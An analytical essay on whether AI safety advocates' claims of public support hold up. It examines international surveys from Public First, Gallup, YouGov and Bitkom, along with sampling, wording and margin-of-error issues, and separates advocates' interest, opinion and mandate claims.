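# Do AI safety advocates speak for the public? The evidence from international surveys

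## What safety advocates say about public support, and what a survey can test

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for limits on advanced artificial intelligence because they think it could escape human control or cause mass death. They include nonprofit organisations, academic computer scientists and some employees of the companies that build the most capable systems. They write mostly about extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.

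Some AI safety advocates want regulation of AI companies. Others want a slowdown in AI development, or a pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. Still others want a prohibition until certain conditions hold. Any of these would affect people who have never heard of the advocates, which may be why the advocates tend to write about humanity, society and the globe. They also often say that most people share their worries. Pollsters have now asked people in many countries about AI, so outsiders can check that claim.

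### Three public statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They call for global action but make no claim about global public opinion. According to the preamble, the Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many "experts and public figures" took the most severe risks seriously.

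The Center made a stronger claim when it wrote to journalists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the expert coalition and then says the statement "affirms growing public sentiment", citing one poll of Americans. Later in the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to prepare for AI. His argument is in tension with the claim about public sentiment, because if the public tends to overlook a danger until it arrives, the case for acting early should not depend on the public already being alarmed.

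On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

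The text requires strong public buy-in to lift the prohibition but not to impose one. It also does not specify whose buy-in is needed (Americans, people in countries with large AI companies, or everyone), how strong it must be, or whether a poll could take the place of a vote.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's launch release, which its website now dates to March 2026, cited a US survey as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. In the same release, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's co-founder and executive director, made a much broader claim. He complained that no AI developer had "been asking humanity if this is OK", and added: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But the survey covered only the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population.

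Bengio, another signatory, wanted the public to have "a much stronger say", which anyone can demand without knowing what the public thinks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. So even signatories to the same two conditions understood the policy differently, and there is no reason to expect survey respondents new to the idea to interpret it more uniformly.

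By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, or about nine for every million people worldwide. Of these, 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and they include Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon. But the signatories are self-selected, and a petition doesn't count people who read it and disagreed.

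"Pacing the Frontier", the most recent of the three texts, came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories were employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees warn that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They do not ask for a stop or a pause now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes.

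The employees make no claim about public opinion. They refer to "society at large" as a party that might need something, whether or not it knows it does. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should come from democratic processes, and that this is impossible while the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. It is also unclear whether the employees speak for their own colleagues. thezvi cites a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with LinkedIn staff figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that about 4 per cent of staff had signed by that evening. The rest may have disagreed, agreed without saying so, or missed the email.

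### Interest, opinion and mandate

Texts like these run together three claims.

The *interest claim* is that a policy would be good for everyone. It could be true even if nobody believed it, so testing it requires evidence about AI systems and about what the policy would do in practice.

The *opinion claim* is that most people already hold the advocates' view.

The *mandate claim* is that the advocates act on people's behalf. A mandate is authority that people give others to act for them, and that they can withdraw. Advocates rarely state this claim in full. They imply it, as when Aguirre reports back on what humanity finds unacceptable.

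Establishing any one of these does not establish the other two. A woman who smells gas and calls the emergency line acts in the interest of everyone in her building, though her neighbours are asleep, have no opinion on the matter and never appointed her. A man who dislikes a new parking scheme may have neighbours who mostly agree with him, but that does not mean they have chosen him to speak for them to the council.

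Surveys test only the opinion claim. They are poor evidence on the interest claim, because most respondents have no special knowledge of whether AI will escape control, and a large majority can be wrong about a technical question in either direction. Surveys can't establish the mandate claim either, because agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire doesn't authorise an organisation to do anything. Majority opposition would still seriously weaken an organisation's claim to speak for the public, but theorists of representation disagree about what majority support would add.

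### Four questions inside the opinion claim

"Most people share our worries" sounds like one proposition. It contains at least four, and a survey can return a different answer to each:

1. Are people worried about AI?
2. Are they worried about extinction or loss of control?
3. How high do they rank that worry among other problems?
4. Do they want the advocates' remedies?

Each claim about public support also depends on which country's public is meant. An advocate who writes about a global priority, or about what humanity thinks, needs survey responses from countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia as well as the United States.

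Someone can worry about AI without believing it threatens humanity, naming it among the country's biggest problems, or supporting a halt to its development. Suppose a survey interviews Teresa, an invented respondent who keeps the books for a dozen small shops in Valparaíso, Chile. She says AI worries her very much, because two clients have replaced her with software and somebody used a clone of her voice to get money out of her mother. But she doesn't think AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control, which she considers the stuff of films. When asked about the biggest problems facing the country, she lists crime, prices and the wait for a hospital appointment, and doesn't think of AI. She would not support a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She wants the police to take voice fraud seriously, and her son is finally passing mathematics with the help of a chatbot.

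Teresa and Geoffrey Hinton count equally in a bar chart of people who worry about AI. An advocate who cites that chart as support for a prohibition wrongly treats her as an ally on three matters. A critic can make the opposite mistake by looking only at fear of extinction, which would overlook anyone who supports a pause solely to protect jobs.

### Reading a survey

How much a few thousand answers can reveal about a whole population depends first on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random, so researchers can generalise from the sample to the population. Online panels usually consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. Link, Piekarski and colleagues (2022), reporting for a task force that the American Association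 for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) set up in 2008, note that most online panels do not recruit by probability methods. In poorer countries, panel members also tend to be more urban, educated and connected than the rest of the population. Pollsters can set quotas or apply weights so that the panel matches the population on age, sex and region, but this does not make it a random sample.

Few surveys of AI opinion use probability samples. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) examined a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, most of them academic. Of the 112 studies they could classify, 18 per cent used probability samples, 39 per cent made some adjustment to a non-probability sample, and 43 per cent recruited online without quotas or adjustments. They describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented". Some surveys also put their attitude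 questions only to respondents who say they have heard of AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is an extreme example of why the sample matters. Kestin and Soares asked 89 people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, quoted word for word. All of them had come to an evening talk at Harvard by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin and Soares warn of self-selection, and the respondents clearly don't represent the American public. Members of online panels are also volunteers, though the problem is far milder there.

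For a probability sample, statisticians can say how far chance alone is likely to have pushed a result. This is the margin of error. With $n$ respondents, of whom a share $p$ give a certain answer, the usual formula is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, the true value would fall within the margin about 95 times in 100. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the formula gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. In the example from AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a result of 58 per cent then means somewhere between 55 and 61. A second thousand respondents trims the margin by only about a point, while a subgroup of 200 within the sample has a margin of 6.9 points. Comparisons between countries need more room than single results do, because both samples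 contribute error: with 1,000 people in each country, the margin on the difference is a little over 4 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

None of this arithmetic applies to volunteer panels, although pollsters often print a margin of error for them. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR calling the practice "misleading". Even in a perfect probability sample, the margin covers only chance error. A badly worded question can cause larger errors, and no formula accounts for them.

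International surveys often summarise results from many countries using the median, which is the middle result when the countries are ranked. If 30, 40, 45, 60 and 70 per cent of adults in five countries are worried, the median is 45 per cent. Each country counts equally, whatever its population, so the median describes the typical country and cannot show what most of humanity thinks. If the country at 30 per cent were India, for example, the share of adults across all five who are worried would probably be well below 45 per cent.

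Survey answers also depend on whether the question names the risk (a prompted answer) or leaves respondents to raise it themselves (an unprompted answer). The difference can be large even on a familiar subject. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters, who had just lived through a financial crisis, which one issue had mattered most to their choice. When the economy was on a list of options, 58 per cent picked it; when voters had to answer in their own words, 35 per cent named it. If many respondents have never considered a risk, a prompt may lead some to form an opinion on the spot, as well as remind others of one they already hold.

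Prompting matters most when a survey measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. The classic measure is an open question from the polling company Gallup about the most important problem facing the country. AAPOR recommends open questions like this for finding out what is on people's minds. A survey question based on the Center for AI Safety's sentence does nearly the opposite. It names the risk and places it alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so respondents only have to agree. They can call any number of things a global priority, so agreeing doesn't require them to rank AI risk against other issues.

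## The case that the public agrees with the advocates

Advocates can claim public support even if AI is nobody's top worry. They can argue that when pollsters describe the danger and the remedy in plain words, more people agree with the advocates than disagree, on both the left and the right and in many countries. If they are right, wanting a pause is not a fringe position, and the governments and companies pressing ahead should explain why they are doing so.

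The Future of Life Institute (2025), summarising its own survey of US adults, writes that "Americans want strong safeguards and regulation in place for advanced AI development". Some politicians argue similarly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in Washington that "the public has had virtually no input" into the AI revolution, and that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* pairs his speech with a poll that Politico published the next day. Sanders was talking about who gets to decide, which no poll can settle. But his complaint is stronger if most people would have decided differently, and the Politico poll is the best evidence that they would have.

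### The Politico poll

Politico commissioned the poll from Public First, a London research firm. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the firm surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany.

Public First offered respondents two positions, roughly that AI is good enough today and developers should pause further work to reduce the risks, or that they should carry on because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the results, support for a pause ranged from 45.1 per cent in Germany to 50.8 per cent in the UK, while support for continuing ranged from 30.6 to 39.8 per cent across the countries surveyed. The pause therefore led by at least five points in every country.

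Politico's article overstates this result by describing it as a majority in favour of a pause. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* relays the article in Greek, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* relays it in Romanian. The UK figure rounds to 51 per cent, a bare majority at best, and the pause won only a plurality in the US and Germany. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, means little if Public First used a volunteer panel, as most online pollsters do.

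An advocate could fairly answer that many of the people who did not choose a pause had no view. In the US, 48 per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know, so about 61 per cent of those who picked a side chose a pause.

The wording is reasonably even-handed, since it gives a reason for each position. But the reason for pausing combines two thoughts, so someone who is tired of finding a chatbot in every app may agree that AI is already good enough without thinking much about the risks. The question also doesn't specify how long the pause would last, who would enforce it, or what would happen if another country carried on.

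Public First also asked how great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk, with the US, France, the UK and Canada near the top of that range. An average of 12 per cent across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent.

The size of the worried majority depends on whether it includes people who called the risk moderate. In the US, 17 per cent said "almost certainly", 20 per cent said the risk was significant and 26 per cent said it was moderate, which together make the 63 per cent in the headlines. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37 per cent. Respondents may also have meant different things by "moderate", such as a one-in-three chance or one in a thousand.

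Advocates can reasonably reply that the risk doesn't need to be large. Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates the campaign group PauseAI in Belgium, compared the situation to boarding a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in mid-air, alluding to an Anthropic employee's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, makes a related point: someone unsure how likely a catastrophe is can still want safety protocols in place before development continues. On this reasoning, the moderates should be counted with the advocates.

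Yet if 63 per cent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity and 48 per cent want a pause, at least 15 per cent see that risk but did not choose a pause. They may have been unsure, thought a pause unworkable, or hoped that better AI would reduce the danger.

### Left and right

The claim that concern crosses party lines holds up well. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the US results by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election (figures in per cent):

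| Answer | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Significant risk | 20 | 17 | 26 |
| Moderate risk | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| At least moderate (sum of the above) | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| Pause development | 48 | 44 | 58 |
| Continue development | 31 | 40 | 28 |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22 | 16 | 13 |

Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and a clear majority of each group saw at least a moderate risk. They differed more over what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by 4, a lead small enough to be chance in a group of several hundred people. "Don't know" was more common among all adults than in either group, so adults who voted for neither candidate must have been less sure.

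Politico found even less partisan division in Europe and Canada. A separate YouGov survey from the same week supports this for Germany, where backing for a conditional pause ran from 61 per cent among supporters of the far-right AfD to 72 per cent among Greens, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Große Mehrheit der Deutschen für KI-Entwicklungspause* (2026). Americans of both parties have also converged in their general concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Few demands for regulating an industry start with such broad support across parties. This may be the most useful finding for the advocates, because a politician in any of these parties could take up their cause without defying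 most of the party's voters.

### Would people accept a cost?

It is easy to favour safety when a question mentions no drawbacks, so Public First asked respondents to choose between two positions. One was that it would be acceptable for their country to fall behind others in AI if this meant developing the technology more responsibly and safely. The other was that their country should not let itself fall behind, even if keeping up meant taking risks. In Canada and the UK, 53 per cent were willing to fall behind, and Politico reported majorities for this in several of the six countries. Nearly half of Trump voters took the opposite position.

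This result deserves more weight than the bare preference for a pause, because opponents of a slowdown most often object that it would mean falling behind. Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage. But Spaniards who agree to fall behind give up less than Americans, who would lose a lead, because the European Union has almost no companies building frontier models, with the French firm Mistral the main exception. The US public matters most to a campaign for a pause, since so many of the companies that would have to stop are American, and voters for the party in the White House are the least willing to fall behind.

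Some evidence suggests that Americans would accept a slower pace anyway. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a poll of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people will argue against being careful, and a voter could choose that option without accepting that China might overtake the US. Public First told respondents outright that the country might lose its place, which makes its question a fairer test.

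Public First also asked whether staff at AI laboratories sincerely believe their own warnings that AI will kill everyone, or are using them as a marketing ploy. In all six countries people leaned towards thinking the warnings were sincere, although Trump voters were more inclined than Harris voters to suspect marketing. Some people in the industry are less trusting, such as Max Junestrand, who runs the legal AI company Legora and told an interviewer that much of the talk was marketing meant to exaggerate what the products can do. Sincere people can be wrong, so the survey doesn't show that the warnings are true, but it does undercut dismissing them on the grounds that ordinary people think they are hype.

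### Fear without experience?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the US, dismissed the poll as a classic techno-panic, in which people fear future harms even though few have occurred so far. He pointed out that a third or more of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI. He argued that most people had heard frightening stories about AI's future but had not yet felt its benefits, and that their fear would eventually ease as they gained experience with it.

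If Chilson is right, the people who use AI most should be the least worried. Pollsters rarely break down fear of AI by use. Age is a rough stand-in, though the pattern differs between countries. In the Fox News poll, American voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI every month, yet they were also more likely to favour a slower pace.

The German figures fit Chilson's account better. *Große Mehrheit will Not-Aus-Schalter für KI-Systeme* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports on a telephone survey that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, conducted in October 2026 with 1,006 people aged 16 and over. Asked about the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, 61 per cent of those aged 65 and over had fundamental fears, compared with 34 per cent of those aged 16 to 29. Young Germans probably also use AI more than older ones, in which case familiarity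 and calm go together there. But old and young differ in many other ways, so familiarity may not explain the gap. Chilson may be right about Germany, but the American figures give his account little support.

### Polls that advocates commission

Advocates paid for polls about extinction from AI before news organisations took much interest in the subject. In July 2023, within two months of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, a US poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 70 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement. In October 2025, the month of its own statement on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute reported that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

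Those two shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of adults must have supported both policies. These adults were not necessarily confused, since one could want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But the overlap suggests that many of them approved of whatever sounded cautious, which is weaker than preferring a pause to the alternatives. Respondents also doubted that anyone would listen. Half expected developers to build "Expert-level" AI, a step below "Superhuman" AI, with minimal safeguards.

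Critics of such polls object that the sponsor chooses the wording. An organisation that wants a pause can ask about a pause "until safety is proven", and few respondents will want to say they favour development before then. It can also leave out questions that might produce awkward answers, or decline to publish the answers. None of this requires dishonesty, since a campaigner who is preoccupied with extinction will naturally frame questions around it.

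The advocates' best reply is that pollsters without a stake in the matter get similar results, and to a large extent they do. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

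Bitkom's survey is even better evidence, because its sponsor has the opposite interest. Bitkom's members sell digital technology, and strict rules for AI would cost many of them money. Even so, 85 per cent of its respondents wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, and 92 per cent wanted an emergency off switch. Bitkom also asked whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk for humanity, and 56 per cent said an opportunity. A campaign group could have left that question out, and the figure for stricter rules alone would give a lopsided picture of German opinion.

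Public First does not look like a partisan pollster either. Google commissioned the firm to survey British attitudes to AI earlier in 2026 (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for Google UK*). The firm belongs to the British Polling Council and undertakes to follow its rules. It has no affiliation with Public First Action, an American political organisation with a similar name (GZERO Media, 2026).

Even polls conducted independently of advocates may not be neutrally worded, however, and the two German polls from September show how much wording can matter. YouGov, working for the newspaper briefing SZ Dossier, interviewed 2,161 eligible voters between 11 and 14 September. When it asked about a temporary halt *if experts have serious doubts that the risks can be sufficiently controlled*, 64 per cent were in favour, 20 per cent were against and 17 per cent did not know. Public First polled Germans from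 13 to 15 September and found 45 per cent in favour of a pause.

German opinion can't have moved 19 points over a weekend. The gap more likely comes from the condition in YouGov's question than from the slight difference in samples, one of which covers eligible voters and the other adults. YouGov asked respondents to suppose that experts have serious doubts and then asked whether to stop. Public First let respondents decide for themselves how serious the risk was, and set the benefits of continuing against it.

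The Future of Life Institute's US figure of just under two-thirds is close to YouGov's in Germany, and both questions included a safety condition. When Public First asked Americans about a pause without one, 48 per cent supported it. The two US polls were eleven months apart, with some alarming news in between, so the comparison is loose, but support was lower without the condition, as in Germany. The critics are right that favourable wording inflates support for a pause, but wrong to blame advocates in particular, because a similar question in a newspaper briefing produced the same boost.

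The reply about independent pollsters works for worry about AI and for regulation, where large majorities appear no matter who pays for the poll. It works less well for a pause, where support falls to about half of the public or a little less once the question offers reasons on both sides. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a September poll, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That finding supports advocates who want a slowdown but not those who want a prohibition, and advocates do not always make clear which they mean when they cite the polls.

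The reply is weakest when pollsters ask people to compare dangers. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a survey that asked respondents to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 per cent in each country included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent picked nuclear war. A person can think, without contradiction, that AI poses a moderate risk to humanity and that several other things are more dangerous, but that person is much less alarmed than the typical signatory of a statement on extinction.

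### Six Western countries

Dnews's headline on Politico's findings described fear of AI sweeping the planet, and Digi24's described panic spreading globally. The article itself describes only a mood across the West. The six countries polled are all in Europe or North America and have about 8 per cent of the world's population. The supporting polls come from the US and Germany.

Advocates have decent evidence when they tell the US Congress or the German Bundestag that voters are worried about AI, and that more of them would pause its development than continue it. This poll does not support the same claim about humanity, because that would include people Public First did not question. The firm does poll outside the West. For a survey published in June 2026, it questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam.

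## The case that the worry is mainly Western

Most of the countries in the Politico poll are among those where people like AI least. Critics of the advocates can therefore argue that people in a few rich countries are uneasy about AI, while most people live elsewhere and look forward to it. On this view, advocates who mistake Western unease for a global mood and campaign for a worldwide halt would be asking people in Vietnam or Nigeria to give up something they want because of a fear they don't share.

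The main evidence for this view comes from Gallup, which added questions about AI to its World Poll in 2026 in partnership with Microsoft.

### A survey of 37 countries

Between April and July 2026, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, although worry is high in the Western ones. Gallup's method was better than that of most AI polls. Gallup selected people aged 15 and over at random and interviewed them face to face, by telephone and online, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (*বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না*, 2026). Random selection makes the margin of error, which was between 2.2 and 4.9 points depending on the country, more meaningful than it would be for a volunteer panel.

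Gallup asked people who had heard of AI which emotions they felt about it. Across countries, a median of 72 per cent felt curious, happy or excited, while a median of 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry (Antipov, 2026, *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*). Cave calls these figures averages in a New York Times report, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in all but three of the 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

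Gallup also asked respondents whether AI would mostly help or harm people in their country, and whether it would mostly improve or worsen their own daily life. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 93 per cent in China and 91 per cent in Vietnam gave the hopeful answer to both. In Singapore, 77 per cent expected AI to help the country and 83 per cent expected it to improve their daily life. Optimists also outnumbered pessimists in all four Latin American countries in the survey: Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico. Medians across countries do not account for population size, so weighting the results by population might well make them even more hopeful.

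News reports disagree about what 36 per cent of Americans said. Cave writes that they saw AI as mostly helpful rather than harmful, and gives the figure directly after other countries' answers about daily life. Crónica presents it as the share who answered negatively. It is almost certainly the share who expect AI to help their country, which is how both Antipov and Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* describe it. It should therefore be compared with the 93 per cent of Chinese who expect AI to help China. Americans may well be more hopeful about their own daily lives, since Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told the New York Times that people in the worried Western countries tend to think AI may be good for them but is less likely to be good for their country.

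China and Vietnam are extreme cases, however. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. There was no such majority in the other 19 countries. Gallup's sample included seven high-income Western countries, so at least 12 of those 19 must be outside that group.

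### How Western is the worry?

The seven were the United States, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. They took the first six places and the eighth when Gallup ranked countries by the share of AI-aware adults who were worried. The United States came first with 74 per cent, the Netherlands was second with 67 per cent, and Malta was the lowest of the seven with 57 per cent. Worry is one of the negative feelings in the survey, so the median for worry alone can't be higher than 41 per cent, which is far below the American figure.

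Diego-Rosell told the New York Times that the cluster of attitudes in Western countries was "pretty unique". He went further in an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), saying that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon".

The ranking supports the first remark better than the second. A country outside the Western group ranked seventh, ahead of Malta, so between 57 and 60 per cent of its AI-aware adults were worried. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine, but not in the Netherlands or Canada. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may feel more negative about AI as a result, though he said the data could not settle this.

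Seven countries are also a small sample of the West, and Diego-Rosell acknowledged that he had not yet seen results for France or Germany. Five of the seven are English-speaking, and the other two are Malta, where English is an official language, and the Netherlands. YouGov has found people in English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans, and Gallup's results may partly reflect the same difference. Gallup plans to publish results for about 140 countries in January 2027, which should show whether the pattern extends to the rest of Europe.

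The survey also found worry in some poor countries and hope in some rich ones. Crónica lists Afghanistan, Palestine, Malawi, Bangladesh and Egypt among the least optimistic countries, and the rich countries Singapore and Israel among the most optimistic. Pessimists outside the West are mostly in places where few people have used AI. In Malawi, for example, only 12 per cent of adults had heard of it, and the survey put its attitude questions only to them.

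### Why the West might worry more

In The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey rejects the explanation that Western people worry more about AI because they are better informed about the danger. If that were the reason, differences between countries would matter less to the argument. Frey argues that AI means different things depending on what a society already has. In rich countries it competes with expensive human expertise, while elsewhere it supplies expertise that people never had. A patient in Lyon who uses an AI assistant could have seen a doctor, whereas a patient in the Sahel may have had only a distant clinic, or nothing. A rice farmer in the Indian state of Bihar who has never met an agronomist has little to lose from a system that can check a yellowing leaf for blight.

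Frey thinks the same logic applies to jobs. If AI helps less experienced workers catch up with experts, companies can move professional work to places where wages are lower. An accountant at one of the four biggest accounting firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. Those firms have cut their British graduate intakes by up to a third since 2023 while hiring more people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. If Frey is right, this justifies both the pessimism of young Western graduates and the optimism of young Indians.

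This is a plausible explanation of why India and France differ, and it fits some difficult cases better than other explanations. Frey points out that a simple East-West contrast fails because only half of Japanese respondents in an Ipsos survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Economic growth doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Argentina and South Africa are optimistic after a generation of stagnation.

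But Gallup's results also include cases that fit Frey's account poorly. Egypt, his example of a country with cheap accountants, is one of only three countries where negative feelings about AI outweigh positive ones. Malawi and Bangladesh should have many people who stand to gain expertise they lack from AI, yet those who have heard of it are among the least optimistic. His account also fits poorly with evidence from the United States. If AI threatens people with costly expertise, richer households should be more nervous than poorer ones. But in a 2025 Quinnipiac poll he cites, 60 per cent of households with incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do them more good than harm day to day, compared with only 26 per cent of those with incomes below $50,000.

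Experience with AI is another possible explanation. Neil Chilson, who called the fears in the Politico poll a techno-panic, predicted that they would ease as people used the technology. Gallup's figures for individuals partly support him. In Canada, 54 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with 72 per cent of less frequent users and 69 per cent of people who had never tried AI. In the United States, the figures were 68, 80 and 74 per cent.

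Between countries, though, the pattern reverses. On average, 29 per cent of people in the seven Western countries used AI every day, compared with 17 per cent in the other 30. Americans who use AI daily are about as worried as the Dutch public, which came second in the ranking. If every American became a daily user and felt as today's daily users do, the United States would still be at or near the top of the ranking. Occasional users are also more worried than people who have never tried AI, in both countries, so a little experience doesn't seem to reduce worry. Gallup does not claim that use reduces worry, since people who already trust AI may use it more.

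Frey's explanation should trouble the advocates as much as their critics. If Western worry is mostly about who will lose out at work, the advocates can't count it as worry about extinction.

### What Gallup's questions leave out

Gallup asked how people felt about AI and whether they expected to benefit, not whether AI might kill everyone or escape human control. Its explanation of AI also pointed respondents towards present-day products. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. People usually took AI to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore defined AI by its uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country.

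Gallup asked about AI in general, which was sensible for a survey about use but makes the results a poor guide to opinion about superintelligence. A shopkeeper in Hanoi might say she feels happy about AI because a chatbot writes her advertisements, but her answer doesn't show whether she thinks companies should build something far smarter than she is. Similarly, a worried American may have been thinking of homework or deepfakes. Gallup's ranking can show that worry about AI in general is stronger in the West, but not whether fear of extinction is stronger there too.

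Many people were also both hopeful and worried. When Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. A South African business owner proudly called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us" because it would know people's weaknesses and personal information. Gallup dropped the either-or question and asked about each feeling separately.

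Because of that decision, the headline result does not show that most people are unafraid, even where a majority have positive feelings. In a country where 72 per cent feel something positive and 41 per cent something negative, at least 13 per cent must feel both. The overlap is much larger in the Netherlands, where 67 per cent of AI-aware people were worried and positive feelings were still more common than negative ones, so at least a third must have reported both.

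Other surveys suggest that people outside the West who are hopeful about AI also have serious reservations. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness across 32 countries, often in the same people. Pew Research Center's *Social media and democracy around the world* covered a different set of 37 countries and found that people in 34 of them tended to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality.

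### Microsoft's part in the survey

In GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*, Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, described the prevailing emotions about AI as "overwhelmingly positive". He was speaking with a Microsoft vice-president in a series that GZERO Media presents in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI and so benefits when people hear that the world is enthusiastic. His description depends heavily on curiosity, which a median of 64 per cent felt. Only 39 per cent felt happy and 34 per cent excited.

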